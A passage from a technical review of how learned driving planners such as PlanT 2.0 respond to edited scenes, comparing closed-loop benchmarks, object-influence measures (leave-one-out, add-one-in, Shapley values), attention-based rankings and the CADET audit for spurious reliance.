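Gerstenecker and colleagues also conclude that the model completely ignores the warning sign. The edit shows only that the sign by itself doesn't trigger a detour. The sign might still affect the path when cones are present. Removing the sign and keeping the cones would test this.

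All of these were open-loop edits of a single moment. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) later built similar scenes in the simulator and let PlanT 2.0 drive through them. For a privileged planner, moving a cone in the simulator is the same as changing its row in the list, except that the scene can now respond to what the vehicle does. The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but only one contains the change under study. The score used here is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the percentage of routes driven successfully.

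Removing the cones but leaving the large warning sign in place lowered PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0, which confirmed the cone result. The model also made a full evasive manoeuvre for a construction site to the right of its lane, which risks a collision with other traffic.

Fail2Drive also adds objects. In one scene a mailbox stands on the centreline, where it doesn't block the ego lane, and PlanT 2.0 swerved widely around it. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that the mailbox's placement resembles that of the cones at a construction site. This is plausible because the network receives a small box near a lane line in both cases. Removing the cones showed that the model doesn't start a detour around a construction site without them, and the mailbox suggests that a single small box in the right place can be enough to start one.

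In another scene, Gerstenecker and colleagues changed an object's class. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the ego vehicle's right of way at a junction, but a careful driver would brake for any car that did so. When the researchers replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car, PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often. The training data may have strengthened the association between emergency vehicles and yielding. When preparing it, they had added rules that stopped PDM-Lite from crossing ahead of the emergency vehicle in these scenarios, even when it had time to.

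PlanT 2.0 did worst where the right response was to stop. In one group of scenes, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the vehicle has to wait until they disappear. PlanT 2.0 scored 69.5% lower on these scenes than on the matching open roads, the largest drop of any model in the comparison. Across the whole benchmark, its score fell from 86.4 to 64.8. The scenes are solvable, since a version of PDM-Lite that the researchers extended to handle them scored 94.6, down only slightly from 96.3.

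### Moving and turning the ego vehicle

PlanT 2.0's inputs are all relative to the ego vehicle, so moving that vehicle changes every box, the route and the road image together. This edit can show whether the planner adapts to a position that the expert rarely or never occupied, but it doesn't isolate the effect of one object.

Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the ego vehicle at three distances from a construction site. From the farthest position, the model planned a good path around it. From the two nearer positions, the model planned roughly the same gradual lane change, and the path ran into the obstacle. A driver there would steer more sharply, or stop first if there wasn't enough room. The steepness of PDM-Lite's lane changes varies very little in the training data, and the researchers infer that the model had memorised its paths.

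The researchers also turned the ego vehicle on the spot in scenes where an obstacle blocks its lane and oncoming traffic fills the other one, so it has to wait whichever way it points. When the vehicle pointed straight ahead, the model planned to drive slowly or wait. In all four scenarios they tried, the predicted speed rose abruptly to the level of normal driving when they had turned the vehicle by about 10 to 15 degrees.

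Gerstenecker and colleagues give an explanation similar to the dashboard brake light example. PDM-Lite, the expert, begins to turn out only when the road is clear, so in the training data a turned vehicle nearly always has a clear road ahead. The angle results from the expert's decision to go, but the network uses it to predict whether to go. The training data also included copies of scenes with the ego vehicle slightly shifted and rotated, to teach recovery from small errors. They report that this reduced the effect but did not remove it.

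The model may also speed up partly because the obstacle is no longer straight in front of it. Turning the vehicle by 15 degrees moves an obstacle 10 metres ahead about 2.6 metres to the side in the planner's coordinates. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by turning the vehicle and then shifting the obstacle back into its path. If deleting the oncoming cars from the turned scene left the predicted speed unchanged, the model would be ignoring them. Under either explanation, it is wrong to plan to drive at normal speed into occupied road.

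The third experiment in this group uses a scenario in which a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle and forces it to brake. PlanT 2.0 predicts waypoints up to two seconds ahead, so its training targets already include braking while the other car is still parked. The network can reproduce these targets only by recognising the scenario in advance. This is easy in CARLA because the arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario.

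Gerstenecker and colleagues took one sample and moved the ego vehicle progressively closer to the parked car. The predicted speed fell as the distance shrank to about 6 metres. Below 6 metres, the model predicted 36 km/h, as though nothing were there.

If the other car is parked and shows no sign of moving, driving past it is normal, and it is strange that the model slowed down earlier. If the car has started to pull out, a driver would brake. The jump to 36 km/h matters because CARLA triggers the parked car according to the ego vehicle's speed. When the planner brakes early, the car stays parked for longer, so the ego vehicle reaches a distance at which, in the expert's drives, the car had already pulled out. The model then accelerates and the two collide.

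### Raising the speed limit

In the last edit, Gerstenecker and colleagues left the objects unchanged and set the speed limit to 50, 100 and 120 km/h in a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road. As the limit rose, the model planned a longer braking distance and a stopping point nearer to the pedestrian. A higher limit is no reason to stop closer to a pedestrian, since a driver chooses where to stop based on the vehicle's actual speed.

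This dependence seems reasonable because the model doesn't receive its own speed, and a high speed limit is decent evidence that the vehicle is moving fast and needs more room to brake. But if the vehicle is moving slowly on a fast road, the planned waypoints may be too far apart for its actual speed, and the controller could stop braking or even accelerate towards the pedestrian.

In preliminary experiments, Gerstenecker and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the planner its own speed, but overall performance fell. They attribute the drop to causal confusion. A planner that knows its own speed can learn to keep driving at that speed, as the blank-image test on VAD suggested. They propose a separate classifier for emergency braking instead.

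### How many scenes, and how unusual they are

Most of these findings rest on very few scenes:

| Edit in the 2025 study | Scenes | How the edited scene differs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Construction site moved, or cones removed | One scene, three versions | Standard sites block the ego lane and include cones |
| Ego vehicle placed closer to a site | One site, three distances | The expert changes lane in nearly the same way every time |
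| Ego vehicle turned during oncoming traffic | Four scenarios, many angles | The expert turns out only when the road is clear |
| Ego vehicle moved towards a parked car | One sample, many distances | The other car has normally pulled out by then |
| Speed limit raised near a pedestrian | One scene, three limits | Each limit is familiar, but perhaps not in this scene |

One scene can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. The turning experiment is the best supported of the five because the jump appeared at similar angles in four scenarios. In 2025 the cone result was as thinly supported as the others, but it now has closed-loop evidence as well.

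Almost none of the edited scenes occur in the standard simulator scenarios. This is a weaker objection here than it is for a zeroed query, which may not correspond to any scene at all. Construction sites in the opposite lane are common on real roads, and a planner ought to handle them. The late approach to the parked car doesn't occur in the expert's drives, but the planner's own early braking leads to it. The largest rotations are more artificial because the edit places a vehicle at 30 degrees in its lane without the earlier motion that would have put it there.

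The order of the object list is another source of error. Removing a cone moves later objects up a place, and Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, found that reordering the same objects could by itself change PlanT 2.0's planned speed by 2.0 metres per second or its path by 1.5 metres, averaged along the path (both 99th percentiles). The change in order probably can't explain an unnecessary detour into another lane, but it might explain a slight change in the path.

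Gerstenecker and colleagues released the trained models and the dataset, and their project page lets visitors rearrange a scene and see how the plan changes. *PCLA*, a framework for running pretrained driving agents in CARLA, also supports the model. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested three trained copies of PlanT 2.0 in an independent closed-loop study. They varied one measured quantity at a time, such as the width of a gap, and ran every setting with three traffic seeds, which is more systematic than the hand-made edits.

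In one series, two parked cars left a gap that narrowed from 3.64 metres to zero. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, and Bulat and colleagues counted any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked. In 12 runs at blocked widths, one copy of PlanT 2.0 stopped three times, made contact six times and passed through a 2.07-metre gap without contact three times. The other two copies never stopped, so a finding from one copy may not hold for another.

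In another test, PlanT 2.0 had to turn left across oncoming traffic. In 29 runs, the gaps between cars were too short for a safe crossing from rest, yet no copy of the model waited. This fits with the turning experiment, although the manoeuvre is different and the standard is strict, since even the rule-based expert waited in only 13 of the 29 runs.

Closed-loop tests can give different results when repeated. Bulat and colleagues ran one setting five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulator's physics diverged. An open-loop edit avoids this because it needs only the network's plan for a fixed input.

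### Whether uniform training data are to blame

Gerstenecker and colleagues trace most of the failures to the training data. CARLA has few kinds of obstacle, and PDM-Lite drives around them in almost the same way, so a network can fit the data by memorising a handful of reactions without learning how obstacles, lanes and free space relate. They recommend more varied obstacles, more varied expert driving and larger safety margins.

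Gerstenecker and colleagues cautiously write that a wider range of obstacles "could likely" reduce the effect. This may well be right, but the edits don't test it. A test would require training the same network on more varied data and then repeating the edits, which they leave to future work.

PlanT 2.0 often keeps accelerating after a crash, very likely because its training data contain only successful drives and so include no examples of what to do after a crash.

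Two of the paper's retraining experiments bear on the question indirectly. Retrained without the road image, the model scored 93.3 on Bench2Drive, against 92.4 with it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A planner can evidently do well on these scenarios without seeing the road layout, which fits the view that the planner gains little in training from learning where obstacles are relative to lanes. Leaving out all samples from Town13, which contains the validation routes, lowered the score on those routes from 28.6 to 13.4. Town13 made up almost 40% of the data, so this version learned from less varied scenes, but it had also never seen the test town, which could account for much of the drop.

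Work on other planners shows that changing the training data can help. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) modified the PDM-Lite expert so that it ignored road users its student couldn't see and braked more cautiously near hazards. They retrained an existing camera-and-lidar planner, TransFuser++, on the same amount of data from the modified expert. Its score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The comparison is clean, but the changes were to what the expert reacted to and how cautiously it drove, not to the variety of obstacles or lane changes.

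*RoG-DAgger* (2026) is closer to the proposed remedy because it continues a planner's training on situations that arise from the planner's own driving. On Fail2Drive's altered routes, the resulting planner beat SimLingo, a camera-based planner, by about 11 percentage points in success rate and 3 points in driving score. It also slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads, even though the CARLA benchmark it was trained for did not include that exact scenario. SimLingo often kept its speed there and crashed. Neither study shows whether better data would remove the dependence on cones, because neither repeated the edits to construction sites.

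The planner's design could also contribute. PlanT 2.0 puts cones and warning signs into one class, which makes them harder to distinguish. It is also trained by plain imitation, without the explicit collision penalty in VAD's training loss. Retraining it on the same data with such a penalty would help separate the effect of the data from that of the training objective.

Results from Bulat and colleagues suggest that a planner's behaviour depends only partly on the expert it learned from. They placed a vending machine sticking out 0.49 to 0.68 metres into the lane, leaving at least 2.32 metres free. The rule-based expert, PDM-Lite, hit it in all 36 runs, and the three copies of PlanT 2.0 passed it cleanly in only 6 of 108 runs, which is consistent with PlanT 2.0 having inherited the expert's narrow margins. But TransFuser++, which also learned from PDM-Lite, touched the machine in only 3 of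 36 runs. It passed cleanly in 8 and did not pass in the other 25.

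## Measuring how much one object matters to the plan

Removing the cones from a construction site changed PlanT 2.0's path so much that nobody needed to measure the effect. Most objects in a street scene have smaller effects, and comparing them requires a number for each one. Researchers most often use leave-one-out influence, the distance between the plan with all objects present and the plan with one of them removed:

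$$\text{LOO}_i = d\big(f(N),\, f(N \setminus \{i\})\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of objects in the scene, $f(N)$ is the plan, and $d$ is a distance between two plans, such as the average gap between corresponding points. *What Do They See?* (2026), a study of vision-language driving models, applies the same idea to camera images from 210 driving scenes. The tested model samples several trajectories for each image, so the study compares two sets of trajectories instead of two single plans. It ranks objects by average displacement and uses the displacement of the last point only to break ties. The two measures can rank objects differently, because an object's effect on the first second of a plan may fade by the end.

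### Two cars that hide each other's influence

Suppose the ego vehicle plans to cover 20 metres on an empty, narrow road. Two parked cars are then added ahead, level with each other on opposite sides, and each sticks out far enough to block the road on its own. The plan shrinks to 12 metres. If a researcher deletes one car, the other still blocks the road and the plan stays at 12 metres. Each car therefore has a leave-one-out influence of zero, although the two cars are the only reason the vehicle stops.

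To measure add-one-in influence, the researcher starts from the empty road and adds one car. Either car alone shortens the plan by 8 metres, so each gets a value of 8.

If both cars are closer to the kerb, the ego vehicle can pass either one alone but can't fit between the two. Deleting either car restores the plan to 20 metres, so each has a leave-one-out influence of 8. Adding either car to the empty road doesn't shorten the plan, so each has an add-one-in influence of zero. The cars are joint causes here, whereas they were redundant causes in the first scene.

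It helps to write $v(S)$ for the number of metres by which a set of objects $S$ shortens the plan, compared with the empty road. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many methods of explaining models into one framework, expresses both measures as signed differences of this kind:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \text{AOI}_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

Each formula tests the object against one background, either everything else or nothing else. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was designed to divide a payout fairly among players, averages over every possible background:

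$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of objects. The weights are easier to understand if one imagines adding the objects to the empty road in a random order. The Shapley value is the average change in the plan at the moment when object $i$ arrives. Two cars can arrive in two orders. In the redundant scene, a car shortens the plan by 8 metres if it arrives first and by nothing if it arrives second, so its value is 4. In the joint scene it contributes nothing if it arrives first and 8 metres if it arrives second, which also averages to 4.

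| Measure, for each car | Redundant causes | Joint causes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 m | 8 m | Would the plan change if only this car disappeared? |
| Add-one-in | 8 m | 0 m | Would this car change the plan by itself? |
| Shapley value | 4 m | 4 m | What share of the total change goes to this car? |

The Shapley value is 4 metres for each object in both scenes, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Its advantage is that the shares always add up to the total effect, here 8 metres, while the leave-one-out values add up to 0 in one scene and 16 in the other. But it poorly predicts the effect of any particular edit, since no single deletion or addition in either scene changes the plan by 4 metres.

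A simple removal test can miss redundant causes, a problem philosophers have long known. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the example of a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Removing any single vote would not change the result, so the test would find that nobody's vote caused the victory. They instead count how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became decisive. If that number is $k$, the voter's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$. Here five other voters would have to switch sides, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

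The same rule does separate the two road scenes. For the outcome "the ego vehicle stops", each redundant car gets 1/2, because removing it changes the outcome only if the other car is removed first, and each joint car gets 1. But the rule needs a yes-or-no outcome, so it gives the same scores whether the cars shorten the plan by 8 metres or by 80.

Perfect redundancy is an extreme case, but queues of traffic often produce partial redundancy. Suppose the nearest car in a queue would shorten the plan by 8 metres alone, the next car by 5, and both together by 8. Leave-one-out gives them 3 and 0 metres, add-one-in gives 8 and 5, and the Shapley values are 5.5 and 2.5. Using only leave-one-out would seriously underestimate the effect of the car that the ego vehicle is following.

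George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, show that testing agents one at a time can miss much of their influence in a crowd. They simulated a robot crossing the path of seven pedestrians on a grid and counted the moves each agent's neighbours left open to it. Then they made other agents stand still, first one at a time and then in groups. For seven of the eight agents, the single changes missed at least one neighbour that restricted the agent's moves as part of a group. For two agents, the single changes revealed no influence at all. Further simulations showed that such group effects became rarer as agents moved farther apart. The grid has no learned planner and the crossing scene was built as an illustration, so the proportions don't carry over to roads, but redundancy is probably more common at a busy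 junction than on an open road.

*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) combines the two kinds of test and applies them to regions of camera images. A set of regions scores well if the planner keeps its decision when it receives only those regions and changes it when they are missing. In both road scenes, the pair of cars would pass both tests but neither car would alone, so scoring sets of objects avoids the problem of scoring single objects.

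### Direction, cost and what the value describes

A distance also doesn't record the direction in which the plan moves. Suppose a cyclist on the left pushes the path half a metre to the right, a parked van on the right pushes it half a metre to the left, and with both present the path stays in the centre. If $v(S)$ is the distance from the empty-road plan, then $v$ is 0.5 for each object alone and 0 for both together. Both Shapley values are then zero, although deleting either object would move the path by half a metre. Computing separate values for speed and for signed sideways position avoids this error.

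Leave-one-out also remains popular because it needs few runs. For $n$ objects, leave-one-out and add-one-in each need $n$ edited runs plus one reference run, while an exact Shapley value needs a run for each of the $2^n$ subsets. With 20 objects, that is 21 runs compared with 1,048,576. The original PlanT took about 10.8 milliseconds per run, so the exact calculation would take around three hours for a single moment of driving if done one run at a time. Researchers can use fewer runs by sampling random orders of the objects, but this introduces some sampling error.

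Shapley values have so far been used more in trajectory prediction, where a network forecasts the movement of another road user. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) removed neighbouring agents from the scene entirely, because a zero or an average in their place could still carry a signal. On nuScenes, the neighbours' contribution was close to zero, about the same as that of a random agent inserted from elsewhere. The neighbours mattered much more in basketball data. Makansi and colleagues warn that a small value doesn't show that a neighbour had no effect on the real person's movement, because the network may have failed to learn the effect.

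These values measure how much closer an agent's presence brings the forecast to what happened, so an agent could move a forecast a long way and still get a value near zero if the new forecast is equally wrong. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, found that many agents make forecasts worse. One network's average error on nuScenes, counting the best of ten forecasts, was 1.053 metres with all agents, 1.116 with none, and 0.961 with only the helpful ones. Picking out the helpful agents requires knowing the true future, so the last figure isn't achievable in practice.

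Jost and colleagues also trained the network five times from different random starting points. Which agents counted as helpful varied between the trained copies nearly as much as if the labels had been random. A planner might be more consistent, but a ranking of objects from one trained copy needs checking on another.

### The Relative Filtered Driving Score

Renz and colleagues made an early attempt to test object rankings when they introduced PlanT in 2022. Their rule-based expert brakes in response to a single vehicle, so a good ranking should put that vehicle first. At each moment, they ran a learned planner without executing its plan and let the expert drive while seeing only the vehicle that the planner ranked highest. Their metric, the Relative Filtered Driving Score, is the expert's driving score under this restriction as a percentage of its normal score.

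| Source of the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| PlanT, by attention | 96.82 |
| PlanCNN, by object removal | 82.83 |
| Nearest vehicle first | 29.13 |

For PlanT, Renz and colleagues added up the attention that the collecting token paid to each vehicle across all layers and heads. PlanCNN is a convolutional network that receives the same vehicles and route drawn as an image. It has no attention weights, so they measured leave-one-out influence by removing one vehicle at a time from the image and recording how far the waypoints moved.

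The low score for choosing the nearest vehicle shows that the test isn't trivial. In one example, two nearby vehicles are driving away quickly and the real danger is a slower one behind them, which PlanT correctly ranks first.

These results do not show that attention ranks objects better than removal does, because the two methods ran on different planners with different inputs and architectures. PlanCNN was also the weaker driver, with a driving score of 77.47 against PlanT's 81.36. If PlanCNN overlooks an important car, removing it will correctly show that the car has no influence on PlanCNN, and the restricted expert may then hit it. A fair comparison would rank PlanT's vehicles by removal as well.

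Even that comparison would measure how useful a ranking is to the expert, not how well it describes the planner. An attention score that always picked out the most dangerous car would score perfectly even if that car had no effect on PlanT's plan. Removal can also score poorly on this test when causes are redundant. If two cars block the road, removing either one alone leaves the plan unchanged, so both get an influence of zero. A harmless third car may then rank first, and the expert sees neither obstacle.

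The choice of reference can reverse the ranking of methods. *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 188 people with US driving licences marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for in short clips. The clips came from Longest6, the benchmark that Renz and colleagues used. Against these labels, ranking objects by nearness had an average precision of 0.630 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.572 for PlanT's attention and 0.466 for ranking by removal. However, the removal method again ran on a different planner, the lidar-based LAV.

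People watch out for cars that might cause trouble, while removal detects only cars that affect the current plan. The best method that Gupta and colleagues tried, which scored 0.710, also checked whether each vehicle would cause a collision if it suddenly stopped, sped up or changed lanes. Human labels are a sensible reference for a system that warns drivers, but they can't show what influenced a particular planner.

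### Adding objects to an empty scene

Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (June 2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, decided against measuring a car's relevance by removing it, because this fails when two cars each give the ego vehicle enough reason to wait. In their example, an ego vehicle turning left at a T-junction has to yield to two approaching cars. If either car is removed, the ego vehicle still waits for the other, so the method labels both irrelevant. They therefore start with an empty road and add one car at a time.

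Lusvarghi and colleagues describe each car as confounding the other's relevance. A confounder is usually something that creates a misleading association between two quantities, and deliberately deleting a car already protects against that. The deletion correctly shows that the ego vehicle would still wait without the first car, but Lusvarghi and colleagues want to answer a different question.

They tested their method with Autoware, an open-source driving system, at one T-junction from CARLA. For each car they fed its true position and future path straight into Autoware's planning modules, and compared the resulting five-second trajectory with the one for an empty road. The car's relevance is the average distance between the two:

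$$\text{ADE}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t^{\varnothing} - p_t^{\{i\}} \rVert_2$$

where $p_t^{\varnothing}$ and $p_t^{\{i\}}$ are the planned positions without and with the car, and $T$ is the number of positions compared. With the ego vehicle crossing at 50 km/h, a car that turned left across its path had a relevance of 6.1 metres. A car that stopped to let it through had a relevance of exactly zero, although human annotators in the data from Gupta and colleagues tend to mark such a car as important.

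Lusvarghi and colleagues repeated this for the cars in 10,000 traffic scenes and trained a small decision-tree model to predict the results. Its typical error was 0.5 metres on values between 0 and 10.4, and it explained 79% of their variance. The model takes 0.9 milliseconds per object, while Autoware takes about 160 milliseconds to compute a new trajectory. For 30 objects, the model would take 27 milliseconds and Autoware nearly five seconds, so only the model is fast enough to use while driving.

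Adding cars one at a time solves the T-junction problem but misses cars that affect the plan only in combination. In the scene with the narrow gap, both parked cars would get a value of zero. Lusvarghi and colleagues leave for future work how objects affect each other's relevance, as well as pedestrians, cyclists and more complicated roads.

The scene with one car also isn't completely free of the others' influence, because the traffic simulator SUMO computes each car's future path with the surrounding traffic present. A car that brakes behind a van in the simulation will still brake when the researchers place it on the road without the van, and the ego vehicle's plan may respond to that braking.

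Add-one-in should work well with PlanT, which can receive a list with one vehicle. It is riskier with VAD or SparseDrive, where emptying the scene means replacing or hiding nearly every agent query, so the result may depend heavily on the replacement value.

### Deleting objects from PlanT 2.0 to test attention

Two of the same researchers, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, used object removal in a large study of PlanT 2.0 to test whether attention weights identify the objects that change the plan. The Relative Filtered Driving Score couldn't be used for this comparison. This time, the attention weights and the effects of removal came from the same planner.

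They generated more than 80,000 scenes in two CARLA towns, with PlanT 2.0 driving the ego vehicle and SUMO controlling the other traffic. In every scene they deleted each object in turn and recorded the change in planned speed, $\Delta v_o$, and the average displacement of the planned path, $\text{ADE}_o$. An object's relevance is

$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

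and the object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is above 1. The two divisors are the noise floors from the reordering test described earlier. Taking the larger ratio makes sense because a slow car ahead may make the ego vehicle brake on a single-lane road but change lanes on a wider one.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez then computed three attention scores for each object. "Last" uses only the final layer, "Sum" adds the weights from all layers and heads, as in the original PlanT study, and "Rollout" multiplies the layers' attention matrices to follow information through the network. All three count only attention from the outputs that determine speed and steering. To decide which objects were relevant, the researchers ranked them by score and found the first score that exceeded the next by more than a factor $\beta$. They counted that object and all those ranked above it as relevant.

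Recall is the share of truly relevant objects that attention finds, and precision is the share of objects picked out by attention that are truly relevant. Last did worst on both. Sum had better recall and Rollout had better precision, but no method did well on both at once. The best figures for Sum come from different settings, with $\beta = 1.1$ for recall and $\beta = 2.0$ for precision:

| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object picked |
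|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane, straight | 98.3% | none in the data | 27.9% |
| Multi-lane, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single-lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Multi-lane, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

When two objects mattered, recall was close to 50%, as one would expect if attention usually found one and missed the other. In one example, two slow cars side by side block both lanes and force the ego vehicle to slow down. Deleting either car changes the plan, so the two are joint causes, but attention picked out only the one in the ego vehicle's lane. In another example, attention picked out a car leaving the intersection ahead and missed one crossing the ego vehicle's path.

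Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that attention favours the car directly ahead because the expert that PlanT 2.0 imitated sets its speed by that car. On a single-lane road, the car ahead is usually the relevant object if there is one. But attention also picks out that car when it is driving fast enough to have no effect, which would explain the low precision.

They also compared how sharply each measure separates relevant from irrelevant objects by dividing a relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for removal than for attention. This is weaker evidence than the recall figures because objects that hardly affect the plan have removal scores near zero, and dividing by a number near zero gives a very large ratio. Softmax attention weights, by contrast, stay above zero even for objects that the planner ignores.

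The main weakness is the use of removal as the causal standard. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez don't discuss the T-junction problem, which led them to reject removal in their other paper. If two cars block the road and attention picks out one of them, the study counts a false positive, because removing that car doesn't change the plan. The same could happen in a queue on a single-lane road, where removing the car ahead may change the speed by less than 2 metres per second if another slow car is just beyond it. The published figures don't show how much of the low precision comes from redundancy and how much from attention to harmless cars.

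Because the noise floors are high, an object that changes the planned speed by 1.9 metres per second (almost 7 km/h) counts as irrelevant unless it also moves the path. Averaging the plan over several random orders of the list, with and without the object, would reduce the noise and allow a lower threshold.

The recall results are more secure. Redundancy can make a removal test understate an object's influence, but it can't make an object without influence look important. Reordering sometimes can, though the thresholds exclude about 99% of its effects on speed and on path. So when attention misses an object whose deletion clearly changes the plan, the miss is very probably real. The finding covers PlanT 2.0, three ways of combining attention weights and one cutoff rule. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez left out methods that also use gradients because those methods are too slow to run while driving,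 but they might do better.

Running both single-object tests on the same scenes would settle much of the doubt about precision. For a scene with 20 objects, this takes 42 runs, including the full and empty scenes. A car with a large add-one-in influence and almost no leave-one-out influence is probably redundant with another, and a researcher could check by deleting the suspected pair together. Testing all 190 pairs would take about two seconds at the original PlanT's speed, but it would still miss the influence of three cars that each block the road, because deleting any two leaves the third in place. Even a complete set of these measurements would not show whether the planner has a good reason to respond to each object.

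## Deleting agent queries and judging whether the reliance is justified

A planner should respond strongly to a braking lead car, so a large leave-one-out influence is often a sign of good driving. To find spurious reliance, meaning dependence on something that gives no good reason to drive differently, a researcher also needs to know how much each object should matter. CADET, Guo and colleagues' audit method, estimates this from the scene's geometry. It flags an agent if deleting that agent changes the plan a lot even though its position and motion make it unlikely to get in the ego vehicle's way. Unlike CausalVAD, which retrains the planner, CADET works on a planner that is already trained.

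### How CADET scores an agent

The first step is to divide each agent's leave-one-out influence, $r_i$, by the largest in the same frame:

$$r_i = \lVert f(Q,e) - f(m_i(Q),e) \rVert_2, \qquad \tilde{I}_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}$$

Here $m_i$ removes agent $i$. The normalized influence $\tilde{I}_i$ is between 0 and 1, and the most influential agent in each frame gets 1.

The second step gives each agent a plausibility:

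$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i, \qquad \tau_i = \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{\text{TTC}_i}{T_{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence. The overlap $\pi_i$ measures how far the agent, or its predicted movement over a short time, lies inside the corridor the ego vehicle will drive through. The class weight $\omega_i$ is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. $\text{TTC}_i$ is the time to collision, and the urgency $\tau_i$ rises towards 1 as it shortens. The urgency is zero for static objects and agents moving away. Taking the larger of $\pi_i$ and $\tau_i$ means a car outside the corridor can still count if it is on a collision course.

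The last step combines the two into a score that Guo and colleagues call physics-grounded causal reliance (PCR):

$$\text{PCR}_i = \tilde{I}_i\,(1-\rho_i)\,(1+\lambda\sigma_i)$$

The term $\sigma_i$ measures how much an agent's influence varies between environments such as sun and rain, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Estimating $\sigma_i$ requires the same agent in several environments, which an audit of single frames can't provide, so in practice the last factor is 1. A gate sets the score to zero if the plausibility is 0.6 or more, and CADET flags every agent that scores above 0.5.

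If deleting the parked car in the example scene changes the plan by 4%, and deleting the lead car, the most influential agent, changes it by 5%, then the parked car's normalized influence is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. The parked car's centre is 3 metres to the side and it is 1.8 metres wide, so its near edge is 2.1 metres from the middle of the lane. The audit of SparseDrive used a lane half-width of 2 metres, so the overlap is zero. The urgency is also zero because the car is stationary. The plausibility is therefore zero and the score is 0.8, and CADET flags the car.

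The table adds three more agents, all with invented values:

| Agent | Influence | Confidence | Overlap or urgency | Class weight | Plausibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Parked car beside the lane | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Van parked partly in the lane | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Half-hidden pedestrian in the lane | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

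CADET would flag the van and the pedestrian, although a driver has to steer around the van and brake for the pedestrian. The van's score is calculated on the assumption that overlap means the share of the van's width inside the corridor. The pedestrian's score is more worrying because it is multiplied by confidence, so doubt about whether the pedestrian is there counts as evidence that the pedestrian can't matter.

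The gate adds no protection at these settings, because an agent with a plausibility of 0.6 can score at most 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is already below the threshold for flagging. This probably partly explains why Guo and colleagues got essentially the same results with the gate anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. An agent with a plausibility of 0.45 gets flagged if it is the most influential in its frame.

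### A benchmark with planted shortcuts

Recorded drives have no labels for spurious reliance, so Guo and colleagues built SpurGen, a set of 400 synthetic scenes with 1,781 objects, and a simple hand-written planner with known faults. The planner correctly brakes for hazards, but it also brakes for mailboxes in every scene and for billboards in sunny scenes.

| Object | Mean influence | Mean plausibility |
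|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the lane or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Influence alone can't separate mailboxes from pedestrians, and plausibility alone can't separate them from trees. Guo and colleagues compared CADET with rules that use only one kind of signal. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

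| Rule for flagging | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies with the weather | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The weather rule misses the mailboxes because the planner brakes for them in all conditions. CADET's F1 stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers added noise to the objects' positions, speeds and confidence values, while no other rule exceeded 0.58.

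The F1 of 0.92 depends on how strong the planner's shortcuts are. It rose to 0.96 on a version with stronger shortcuts and fell to 0.61 on one with weak ones. A well-trained planner is probably closer to the version with weak shortcuts.

The benchmark is also built on the same assumptions as CADET. Its spurious objects are all static things that usually stand beside the road, the same objects that the plausibility formula gives lower scores. The result shows that combining influence with plausibility works well when harmless-looking objects really are irrelevant. To test that assumption, the benchmark would need some roadside objects that a good driver slows down for.

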